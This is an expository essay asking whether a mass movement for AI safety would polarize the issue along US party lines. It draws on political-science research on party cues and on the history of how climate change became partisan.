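# Would a mass movement turn AI safety into a partisan issue?

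## The argument that a mass movement would make AI safety partisan

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including deliberate misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. It began as a research field and is now also a policy cause. Its supporters want governments to make developers test their most powerful systems or even delay them, but they disagree about how to win such rules. Insiders try to persuade officials, legislators and experts, mostly in private, while outsiders want to build a mass base of ordinary voters who care about the issue and can reward or punish politicians over it. A common objection to the outsiders' plan is that it would tie AI safety to one American party and bring lasting opposition from the other, as happened with climate change.

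Insiders did most of the work on AI safety until about 2023. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a 2025 news article, credits them with the transparency rules in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act, and the hiring of talent from leading companies by Britain's AI Security Institute to test those companies' models. But Donald Trump's administration rescinded Biden's order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

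Outsiders treat such reversals as a reason to appeal to the public. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any policy that could pass under present political constraints would be far too weak, however ingenious, so advocates should first make a pause in AI development politically thinkable. Transformer's later article *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults the field for sounding the alarm before it had a coalition broad enough to turn public anxiety into political action.

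Felix De Simone, an organizer at the protest group PauseAI US, shares insiders' fear of partisanship. He told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in the United States and that his cause had to avoid this "at all costs". In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht objects to a mass movement on different grounds, arguing that neither the ideas of AI safety nor its shifting policy demands suit a mass audience.

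### The worry in five premises

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum post that leans hesitantly toward the insiders, gives one of the fuller versions of this argument. It argues that if the public split into "pro-safety" and "anti-safety" camps along party lines, advocates would find it harder to cooperate with the anti-safety party and its allies. Debate would also become less rational, because it is harder to speak honestly to millions of people than to a few officials. Finally, the post predicts that the pro-safety party's ideology would shape policy, so legitimate concerns that fit badly with that ideology would get less attention. This would harm AI safety even if the pro-safety party kept winning elections.

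The post moves quickly from the movement to the damage. Spelled out, the argument needs these steps:

1. A mass movement raises the salience of AI safety, which is how much the issue matters to voters compared with other issues.
2. Once the issue is salient, elites begin to send party cues about it. Elites are politicians, officials, prominent commentators and organized interests whose positions reach the public. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to form their own view.
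3. The cues from the two parties point in opposite directions.
4. Voters follow their own party's cues, and a partisan gap opens. The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who hold it, in points. Polarization is the growth of that gap over time, among voters or among politicians.
5. The party that comes down against AI safety stays against it for years, and has enough power to block policy.

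The conclusion is that a movement would leave AI safety with worse prospects than quiet persuasion would.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If, for illustration, each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That may still be too high a risk for a cause that needs federal law. But the conclusion is about the risk a movement adds, so the 33% has to be compared with the risk without one. If there were a 25% chance of one party becoming hostile to AI safety without a movement, the movement would add about 8 percentage points, and advocates should weigh its benefits against that increase.

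The first premise is hard to reconcile with another claim in *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, that ordinary people rarely care about a risk that feels remote and strange. If that claim is right, a movement might never make the issue much more salient. Both claims can be true only if a movement can be too weak to win over the public but still visible enough to provoke the parties.

A movement's own conduct could help make the third premise true. A cause's most extreme activists can help or harm its moderates, which is called the radical flank effect. Violent activists would give hostile politicians an easy target. A campaign funded by rich donors also invites accusations of astroturfing, which means making a funded campaign look like spontaneous public feeling.

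The history of gun control suggests that the fifth premise, that partisanship blocks policy, is too simple. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones distinguish between issues that a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles in technical terms, where policy changes a little at a time, and issues of general partisan debate, where policy changes suddenly and on ideological grounds. American gun control moved toward partisan debate after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Partisanship brought larger policy swings in both directions. Some states went on to let people carry guns without a permit, while others passed "red-flag" laws that let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous. Yet many voters in both parties still favor keeping guns from people under domestic-violence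 restraining orders.

### The American setting

The debate is mostly about the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies. The two-party system there adds to the worry, because a cause that loses one party loses roughly half of all legislators and has no third party to turn to. In a parliament of six parties, it could still look for a majority among the other five. Each American party also gains from the other's losses, so each has a reason to attack causes the other adopts.

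Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a party may be unable to pass them alone even after a landslide. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the November 2026 midterm elections that Democrats might hold 56 seats. They would still need four Republican votes and Trump's signature. Hashim thought they could get both and expected a strong AI law within months, partly because defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy the president. Laws and orders that one party makes alone are also at risk of being reversed when the other party takes power.

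Much of the recent conflict has been over preemption: a federal rule that overrides state laws, here state laws on AI. The main events are these:

- October 2023: Biden, a Democrat, signs an executive order on AI.
- January 2025: Trump, a Republican, revokes it on returning to office.
- November 2025: Republicans in Congress renew an attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.
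- December 2025: Trump orders the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. The chronology in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) continues with a White House framework in March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
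- June 2026: Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put out a draft House bill with three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November Trahan wants "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would survive.
- November 2026: Democrats win both the House and the Senate, taking at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported.

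### Two replies

Defenders of a mass base can deny the third and fourth premises by arguing that concern about AI crosses party lines and may continue to do so. Polls in 2026 support the claim that it does now, but votes in state legislatures are a tougher test because they commit politicians in public. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found that Republican-led states such as Idaho and Nebraska and Democratic-led states such as Connecticut and Oregon were passing limits on chatbots. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a bill on catastrophic risk. It would require developers of large models to have plans for preventing disasters such as a biological attack, and to let an independent auditor check that they follow their own policies.

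Levy also reported two cases that point the other way. The White House sent Utah lawmakers a one-sentence memo opposing a bill modeled on the laws of California and New York, and the bill stalled. The Florida House refused to advance an AI bill that the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had championed, and its speaker cited Trump's wish to leave regulation to the federal government. Two states are thin evidence, but both outcomes are what one would expect if Republican support for AI rules depended partly on Trump not opposing them.

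There may also be a pseudo-consensus, in which agreement on weak measures hides disagreement over stronger ones. A legislator risks little by voting to make companies tell people when they are talking to a machine. Requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be a much harder test of that agreement. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* reported in mid-2024 that people disagreed even about the term "AI safety", which everyone professed to support. Elon Musk was leading an effort to redefine the term as removing limits on what AI systems may say, limits that he and his allies regarded as censorship.

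The other reply accepts that AI safety may become partisan but denies that a movement would be the cause. Events in autumn 2026 give this reply some support. Curi (2026) reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* that Democrats were spending $4 million on advertisements about AI against Republican incumbents in four closely fought House races. A day later, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that mentions of technology on X by 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates had nearly quadrupled since January. Republicans, meanwhile, were caught between worried voters and a president who had embraced the industry.

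That count comes from research for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that advocates regulation, and it covers technology in general. The candidates' press releases on technology focused most on data centers and banning phones in schools, so the count is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. It also doesn't rule out a role for activism, since local protests against data centers had helped make public anger visible. But it does show politicians sending party cues for their own electoral reasons when no mass movement for AI safety existed.

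*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues that politicians mostly want to get things done, and that the parties settle matters such as corn subsidies and copyright extensions together while the public pays no attention. It says the people who polarize an issue are mainly outside government and make money from anger. But it grants that AI had already become politicized, though advocates had done little to cause it, and suggests that a few enthusiasts arguing on X may be enough to make politicians take sides. That leaves the narrower claim that public campaigns could make the politicization worse. It also leaves a problem for insiders, because discretion protects a cause only until party leaders see an advantage in taking it up.

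### Voters, politicians, salience and ownership

People who call an issue "partisan" may mean that voters disagree along party lines or that politicians do, and an issue can be partisan in one sense but not the other. In September 2026, Winsor wrote in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that overwhelming majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted tougher rules for AI. A Republican president was then trying to override existing state rules.

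Salience is a separate matter, since voters can agree about an issue and still ignore it on election day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cited a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. Hashim doubted that AI had decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Either way, a voter who is angry about a nearby data center may have no opinion about losing control of advanced AI.

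Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party cares more about an issue or handles it better. In September, Winsor thought that neither party had claimed AI. By the end of October, Mills and Curi could cite a poll in which likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to it. One poll does not establish a lasting belief. If Democrats did come to own the issue, fewer people would look to Republican politicians for AI safety, but Republican voters would not necessarily oppose it.

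The partisan gap is also easy to misread. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support mandatory safety tests for powerful AI models. The gap is 20 points, but a large majority of each party is in favor. If the figures were 60% and 40%, the gap would still be 20 points, but most Democrats would support the tests and most Republicans would not. A gap at one moment also doesn't mean the parties are polarizing. If support had risen over the past year from 80% to 90% among Democrats and from 60% to 70% among Republicans, the gap would not have changed.

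A 20-point gap can matter even when most voters in both parties are in favor. In the first case, out of 100 voters from each party, 10 Democrats and 30 Republicans oppose the tests, so three-quarters of the opponents are Republicans. A Republican politician has to win a primary, the election in which mostly Republican voters choose the party's candidate. If the 30 Republican opponents care intensely and the 70 supporters hardly think about the tests, opposing them may be safer, and Republican politicians could turn against a measure that most of their voters favor.

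## How voters take positions from party leaders

The fourth premise of the worry is that voters follow their own party's cues. On many issues they have little else to guide them. Few people will read a bill on testing AI models, and fewer could judge whether the tests would work, but most know which party they trust.

Voters have to hear a cue before they can respond to it. Suppose several Republican senators come out against the bill, and news programs and podcasts report it. People who follow politics hear the report, but many others miss it. The senators' party then affects how those who heard the report respond. A Republican who knows nothing else about the bill now has a reason to oppose it, while a Democrat may take the same news as a reason to support it.

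### Zaller's model

The best-known account of these stages comes from the political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In simple form, his model is:

chance of changing a view = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

People who pay more attention to politics receive more political messages, but they are also better at spotting the ones that clash with their loyalties. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, people resist such messages only to the extent that they know enough to see the clash.

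This example uses invented numbers. Two Republicans have no view yet on a rule that would make companies test AI models before release. The attentive one has a 90% chance of receiving any prominent message about the rule, and the inattentive one has a 20% chance. Each has an 80% chance of accepting a message they receive and see no reason to resist. The attentive Republican recognizes when a message comes only from Democrats, and then has a 10% chance of accepting it. The inattentive one can't tell which party is behind a message, so still has an 80% chance of accepting it.

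| Situation | Republican | Message | Receives | Accepts | Changes view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of both parties back the rule | Attentive | For | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| | Inattentive | For | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Democratic leaders back it, Republican leaders oppose it | Attentive | For | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| | Attentive | Against | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| | Inattentive | For | 20% | 80% | 16% |
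| | Inattentive | Against | 20% | 80% | 16% |

Republicans who follow politics closely are much more likely than other Republicans to come to support the rule when leaders of both parties agree, and much more likely to turn against it when the parties split. Republicans who pay less attention are as likely to move one way as the other. If Democrats behave the same way, a partisan gap opens first among people who follow politics closely, and a poll of the whole public may barely show it.

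The people most likely to be persuaded by the other party's message can be those who follow the news moderately, because they follow it enough to hear the message but not enough to dismiss it. For example, someone with a 50% chance of receiving a Democratic message and a 50% chance of accepting it if they do has a 25% chance of changing their view, which is higher than for either Republican in the table.

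Leaders of the same party may also disagree. If prominent Republicans argue on both sides, an attentive Republican hears both messages from people they trust. With a 40% chance of accepting each message, they have a 36% chance of moving in either direction, and Republicans' overall opinion stays roughly the same. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) had already extended the model to people who hear two opposing streams of messages.

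A mass movement would mainly change the first factor. Suppose it raised the inattentive Republican's chance of receiving messages from 20% to 60%. If leaders of both parties backed the rule, that person's chance of coming to support it would rise from 16% to 48%. If the parties had split, that person would hear more messages from both sides and, in time, learn more about which party took which side. On this model, publicity spreads the leaders' agreement or division to more voters, so the danger of drawing more attention to AI safety depends heavily on whether the parties' cues conflict.

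### Experiments on following one's own party

Critics of mass politics have most reason to cite the experiments in *Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen. In the first, 72 college students with strong liberal or conservative views read an invented news report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance and food stamps. The other paid $250 a month for at most 18 months and offered no food stamps. Students read that the plan came either from Democrats, with the support of 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or from Republicans, with the figures reversed.

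The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. For conservatives the averages were 2.69 and 5.49. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no significant effect on either group's ratings.

The students could tell the plans apart, since liberals in a second experiment who received no party information preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. The preference reversed among other liberals, who were told that Democrats backed the harsh plan or that Republicans backed the generous one. They gave the harsh plan 5.00 and the generous one 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the rest.

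In later experiments, Cohen found that students who received party information remembered about as many details of the policy as those who didn't, which suggests that they hadn't stopped reading when they saw the party label. But the party information changed how they pictured the policy. When liberal students heard that Democrats opposed a job-training program, they thought less about useful training and good wages and more about menial work. Without party information, 76% of liberal students wrote an editorial in favor of the program, while 71% of those who heard that Democrats opposed it wrote against it. The students also rated their party's position as a minor influence on their views, so pollsters can't detect cue-taking just by asking people for their reasons.

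These are very large effects from very small samples. Cohen deliberately recruited committed partisans, and few real bills are reported to have the support of 95% of one party. The first report also quoted politicians' arguments, but in a follow-up with 29 liberals that left out the quotations, Democratic opposition still lowered support for the generous plan from 5.20 to 4.07. Because most of the reports gave both parties' positions, it is hard to separate liberals' movement toward Democrats from their movement away from Republicans.

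Donald Trump later made a cleaner test possible, because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) told some survey respondents about his liberal positions and others about his conservative ones. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they were told Trump held. Those most likely to follow him included strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. If ideology had been guiding the conservatives, they should have been the hardest to move in a liberal direction.

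The result for people who know little about politics fits Zaller's model, though it seems to contradict it. In a survey experiment, the researcher shows everyone the cue, so nearly all of them receive it. Outside the survey, people who ignore politics would often never learn what Trump thought. Experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people accept a cue than of how many would receive it.

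In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) repeated the test with 978 people and 20 issues. Respondents first rated how much they cared about each issue. Some weeks later they gave their positions, with a statement by Trump randomly included or left out. The researchers scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0.

A liberal statement from Trump moved Republicans who didn't care about an issue at all by 0.32 in the liberal direction, and those who cared very much by 0.22. A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 people in every 100 switching from opposition to support. A conservative statement moved Republicans who didn't care by only 0.06 in the conservative direction, but those who cared very much by 0.18. So caring about an issue seems to make people less responsive to a leader's statement that goes against their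 party's usual ideology, and more responsive to one that fits it. The margins of error overlap, so this pattern is only suggestive.

Barber and Pope found that people resisted party cues more on issues they personally cared about, but not on issues that mattered more to the public as a whole. A movement could therefore make AI a prominent topic without making any given voter's opinion harder to shift. And if Republicans came to regard opposition to AI rules as the normal conservative position, the ones who cared most about AI might be the quickest to adopt it.

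Leaders may be especially persuasive when they take positions their party usually opposes. Trump's liberal statements shifted Republicans' views more than his conservative ones did, perhaps partly because Republicans had more room to move in that direction. Cohen's students also rated a plan more highly when it went against its supporters' usual views, as when Republicans backed a generous plan.

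### Evidence from outside the laboratory

A survey experiment usually measures opinion minutes after the cue. To see whether people follow leaders over months, researchers need panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz used them in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) to study what happened when an issue became prominent during a campaign.

One of Lenz's cases was the 2000 presidential election, in which George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes and Al Gore attacked the idea. Voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the one they already preferred. Lenz found little sign that people who already liked the proposal moved toward Bush, as they should have if they were choosing a candidate on this issue. The surveys recorded people's choice of candidate before their views on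 the policy changed, which is strong evidence that the choice influenced the views.

Voters outside the United States, including those in multiparty systems, also take positions from their parties. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland, where voters generally like welfare programs. They found that voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own parties had started. The reforms changed actual benefits, so these voters had more at stake than Cohen's students did.

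### Cues from the other party

A leader can also drive opponents away from a policy by supporting it. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), the political scientist Stephen Nicholson reported survey experiments from the 2008 presidential campaign in which some respondents learned where Barack Obama or John McCain stood on a policy. Respondents were not persuaded by their own candidate's endorsement, but they became less supportive of a policy when the opposing candidate endorsed it.

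Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, found a related pattern on trade. In 2023 they asked 964 volunteers about an imaginary trade agreement between the United States and Britain. A control group read only a description. The others also read that most members of Congress from one party, or from both, supported or opposed it. Cues that should make people more hostile did so:

- Opposition from a person's own party lowered support by about 20 percentage points.
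- Opposition from both parties lowered it by about 15.
- Support from the opposing party lowered it by 10 to 13.

Three kinds of cue should have raised people's support but had no clear effect: support from their own party, opposition from the other party, and support from both parties.

The pattern may be lopsided because about 80% of respondents supported the agreement, which left little room for support to rise. But Ma and Miles found the same pattern when they asked whether the agreement would benefit respondents or their communities, and people started out less positive on those questions.

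Ma and Miles then ran a second experiment with 974 people. Hostile cues again lowered support for a trade agreement, this time with Japan, but had no detectable effect on views of an income-tax cut for households earning under $100,000 or of looser rules on hiring 14- and 15-year-olds. Ma and Miles think hostile cues about trade make people worry that they will lose out, whereas people can judge the tax cut by their own income and child labor by their moral views. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment measured anxiety. The volunteers were also unusually well educated, and 65% of those in the first survey had college degrees.

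AI safety looks more like the trade agreement than the tax cut, since its effects are hard to foresee and its measures are complicated. Majorities in both parties also already support it. If the pattern carries over, hostile leaders would lower support more than friendly ones would raise it. A prominent Democrat's endorsement could then drive away Republicans without winning over many Democrats.

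However, voters can also move toward the opposing party's position. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports experiments in which people took the other side's position into account and became more moderate when they also knew their own party's position and could express degrees of support for a policy. This suggests that it is risky for one party to stay silent. If only Democrats have spoken about an AI bill, Republicans may guess that their own party opposes it.

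### Where cues stop working

John Bullock's *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) challenged the view that voters ignore policy. In two experiments, he varied both the content of a health-care policy and the parties' positions on it. The content affected participants' views at least as much as the parties' positions did, and knowing those positions didn't stop participants from thinking about the policy. Bullock cautioned that people seldom have this much information about real policies.

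Bullock's results are hard to reconcile with Cohen's, because Cohen's students had plenty of detail too. The participants may explain the difference, since Cohen chose a few dozen strong partisans at a time. More recent work supports Bullock's view that information helps. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that people given clear information about a policy were less likely to let party cues dictate their opinion. Encouraging people to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. This is an argument for campaigns to explain what a rule would do rather than urge voters to set party loyalty aside.

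The broadest test comes from Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023). In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, they gave about 4,500 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 issues, using 48 messages. Some people also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side from the message. The leader's position influenced people, often more than the message did. But the message persuaded them about as much when they knew their leader disagreed with it as when they weren't told the leader's view. *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (Brailey and Kelly, 2024) reanalyzed the data and confirmed the result.

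Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, explains that people treated the party leaders' cue and the argument as separate evidence and combined them. Suppose 75% of each party supports an AI rule, a good argument adds 5 points in both parties, and opposition from Republican leaders takes 8 points off Republican support. Support would then be 80% among Democrats and 72% among Republicans, compared with 75% and 67% without the argument. The argument raises support in both parties but leaves the gap between them at 8 points, so advocates who look only at the gap would wrongly conclude that their persuasion had failed.

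Party leaders have a larger advantage over opposing arguments in real politics than in this experiment. The experiment presented leaders' positions without supporting arguments, whereas a real president's position usually comes with a week of friendly commentary. A real voter may also hear the leader's view many times and the opposing argument once.

Zaller later concluded that he had overstated the influence of elites. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, he defended the core of his model but wrote that his book had exaggerated the importance of the opinions it explained, which are the positions people state in surveys after hearing from elites. He thought it had paid too little attention to opinions that leaders can't easily shape, including some that citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster. A vague dread of AI could be such an opinion. Leaders might then find it easy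 to change what voters say about licensing AI models but hard to make them comfortable with AI.

### When cues should be strong or weak

Cues should be strongest on new and technical issues, where voters have no firm views and the meaning of a policy is open to interpretation. Cohen expected weak effects on issues where people have already settled what the moral stakes are, such as abortion. Cues should also be weaker when a party's leaders disagree. Barber and Pope cite an experiment by Alexander Agadjanian (2020), in which conflicting information from within a party weakened the effect of its cues. Personal experience should weaken them too, because people whose electricity bills have gone up can form an opinion about it without hearing from a politician.

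When an issue has low salience, voters' opinions on it are easy to change because they have hardly thought about it, but few voters hear what party leaders say about it. The largest shifts should therefore come when an unfamiliar issue suddenly gets heavy coverage and the parties' leaders take opposite sides.

Applied to AI, this gives several predictions:

- After the parties' leaders split, the partisan gap should widen first among people who follow politics closely.
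- It should widen more on technical measures, such as outside audits of AI models, than on nearby data centers or children's use of chatbots.
- Republican voters should move less while prominent Republicans disagree with one another, as Trump and Ron DeSantis have over state AI laws, than they would if those leaders united against regulation.
- Where support starts high, opposition from a party's own leaders should lower it more than their endorsement raises it.
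- Good arguments should still add support in both parties after a split, even if the gap stays the same.

The fourth premise would be much less plausible if Republican leaders united against a technical AI rule, most Republican voters heard about their leaders' opposition, and those voters still supported the rule as much as before.

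## How climate change became a partisan issue in the United States

In 1997, Republicans were about as likely as Democrats to believe that global warming had begun. By 2026 they were about a third as likely. The polling firm Gallup has asked the same question throughout, about when the effects of global warming will begin, and the table shows how many people answered that they already had. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from *Climate-Change Views*, by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, and those for March 2026 come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

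| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The gap widened by 55 points as belief rose by 36 points among Democrats and fell by 19 among Republicans, so the rise among Democrats accounts for about two-thirds of the change. Part of the fall among Republicans may come from people leaving the party rather than changing their minds. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024), which draws on national surveys going back to 1997, notes that fewer Americans now call themselves Republicans and more call themselves independents. If those who left were the Republicans most worried about the climate, their departure alone would have lowered belief within the party.

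The parties are just as far apart on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported a Pew poll in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal climate policy. In the decade Pew has asked that question, the gap has never been below 51 points.

### Before Kyoto

Conservative governments were early supporters of climate action. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* notes that Ronald Reagan's administration was the main architect of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that summarizes climate science. Reagan also championed a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which the Senate ratified unanimously. In 1992 the Senate approved, without recording individual votes, the UN's framework treaty on climate change, which President George H. W. Bush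 supported.

From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, according to Dunlap, Democratic voters were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republican voters to want more spending on the environment. Members of Congress divided sooner than voters did. Their votes on environmental bills had differed modestly by party since 1970, and the gap became much more noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994.

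AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, blames the partisan split on the alliances that environmentalists and industry made. Environmentalists and climate scientists worked with Democrats in Congress, especially Al Gore, and made no serious effort to find a Republican of similar standing. In 1992 the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly kept out of party politics endorsed Bill Clinton and his running mate, Gore. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies had founded the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to fight climate policy, and it allied with conservative think tanks.

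Clinton's first big proposal, in 1993, was a tax on energy. It exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, though both emit almost no carbon dioxide. The administration then exempted particular industries, which encouraged others to ask for exemptions. Congress instead passed a much weaker tax on gasoline, and the episode helped Republicans in the 1994 election.

### Kyoto and the first split among voters

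In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that restricted developed countries but not developing ones. That December, after Gore flew to Japan to rescue the talks, negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which restricted only developed countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate.

The administration had spent the autumn campaigning for the treaty, while prominent Republicans, conservative commentators and industry advertisements attacked it. In *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) measured public opinion before and after this debate. Interviewers telephoned 688 adults in September and early October, and another 725 between late December and mid-February.

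Overall opinion barely changed, with the share who thought the world had been warming going from 77% to 79%. But Resources' *American Opinion on Global Warming*, a magazine article by the same researchers, shows that belief rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, widening the gap from 4 points to 17. On future warming, the shift was among strong Republicans instead, with the share who expected it falling from 67% to 55%.

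Zaller's model predicts that such a gap will open first among people who follow politics closely. Here it grew from 1 to 20 points among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, and only from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. This may still fit the model, because a strong partisan can follow politics closely and know little or nothing about the climate. Such a person would hear the cues and have few views of their own to weigh against them. Each survey also had only about 700 people, so strong partisans who knew little about the subject can only have numbered in the dozens.

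The 1997 surveys give anyone planning a publicity campaign reason for concern. Over about four months, people saw more news about global warming, thought about it more and became surer of their opinions, and the partisan gap widened. But the publicity came from a president, his opponents, advertisers and the press, not from a popular movement.

### From Kyoto to cap and trade

George W. Bush, who defeated Gore in the 2000 presidential election, rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Gore, whom about half of voters had voted against, became the country's best-known climate campaigner, and his film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. AI Impacts reports that the film left overall public opinion unchanged, while more Democrats became climate activists and Republicans grew more skeptical. *Apocalypse Fatigue* (Common Dreams, 2009) reports that many observers blamed Gore's leading role for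 much of the polarization.

In 2008, Republican leaders had not yet settled on opposing climate action. The party's platform that year accepted that human economic activity had increased the carbon in the atmosphere and called for measured steps to limit the effects, though it also warned against doomsday scenarios and central control of the economy. The party's nominee, John McCain, had sponsored a bill to cap emissions. The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax?* (2016) describes his and Barack Obama's positions on climate change as nearly identical.

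Yet in March 2008 the gap between Republicans and Democrats on Gallup's question was already 35 points. Republican voters had become more skeptical about climate change than John McCain, whom they were about to nominate, and his candidacy did not make them less so, perhaps because many other Republican politicians disagreed with him.

In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. The Senate's Democratic leaders gave up on a companion bill in July 2010 without holding a vote. A month earlier, Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his primary by a huge margin. Other things also hurt him, including his vote for the bank bailout. Few Republicans in Congress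 proposed a carbon tax after his defeat.

### Party cues in the news

Republicans could have become skeptical of climate change by following Republican politicians or by reacting against Democratic ones. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found more evidence of the second. They combined nearly 200 polls into a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one from 1986, and used software to analyze news coverage over the same period. Cues from Democratic politicians were common. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party elites, especially Democrats. A survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, gave further evidence that the cues helped cause these changes.

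This fits Nicholson's finding that people can turn against a policy because the other party's candidate endorses it. But a series of polls can't fully separate the effect of Democrats talking about the climate from other influences. Democrats had most reason to talk about it when they were promoting a treaty or a bill, and at those times voters were also hearing from industry and learning what the remedies might cost.

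Many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus on both climate change and evolution, but politicians argue much more about climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, used this difference to test whether cues from politicians influence these doubts. Conservatives who received more political news were more skeptical about climate change but no more skeptical about evolution, as we would expect if the cues matter.

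Tesler also found that in the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. So although the first split in 1997 was widest among people who knew little about the subject, the later pattern fit Zaller's model. In Tesler's survey experiment, Americans appeared likely to be less skeptical of man-made warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it, but the same was not true of evolution.

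*Elite Cues, Media Coverage, and Public Concern* (2017), by Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle, used 74 surveys from 2002 to 2013 to study public worry about climate change. Politicians' cues, the weather, the economy and advocacy groups' campaigns all affected how worried people were, but giving the public scientific information had no effect. These estimates are tentative because the study covered only about 50 quarters and considered many possible causes. It also tracked the nation's overall worry rather than the gap between the parties.

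Donald Trump's first term doesn't fit well with the view that Republicans simply follow their leaders. He consistently downplayed or denied global warming, but Quartz's *Trump has been astonishingly successful at getting Republicans to believe in climate* reported Monmouth University polls in which Republican belief in climate change rose from 49% in 2015 to 64% during his presidency. Merkley and Stecula's account could explain this, since Republicans no longer had a Democratic president to react against. If Republicans did become more receptive to the issue, though, the change didn't last. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who worried a great deal about climate change averaged 15% from 2009 to 2016 and 11% since, with a low of 6% in 2026.

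### Money from threatened industries

Another explanation starts with the companies that stood to lose from climate action. Dunlap and the sociologist Aaron McCright studied what conservative think tanks published about global warming between 1990 and 1997. The most common claims were that the evidence was highly uncertain and that action would harm the economy. According to AI Impacts, Congress held fewer climate hearings after Republicans took the House, and those hearings featured similar numbers of skeptics and mainstream scientists. Journalists who wanted to seem balanced then gave the skeptics far more space than their numbers justified.

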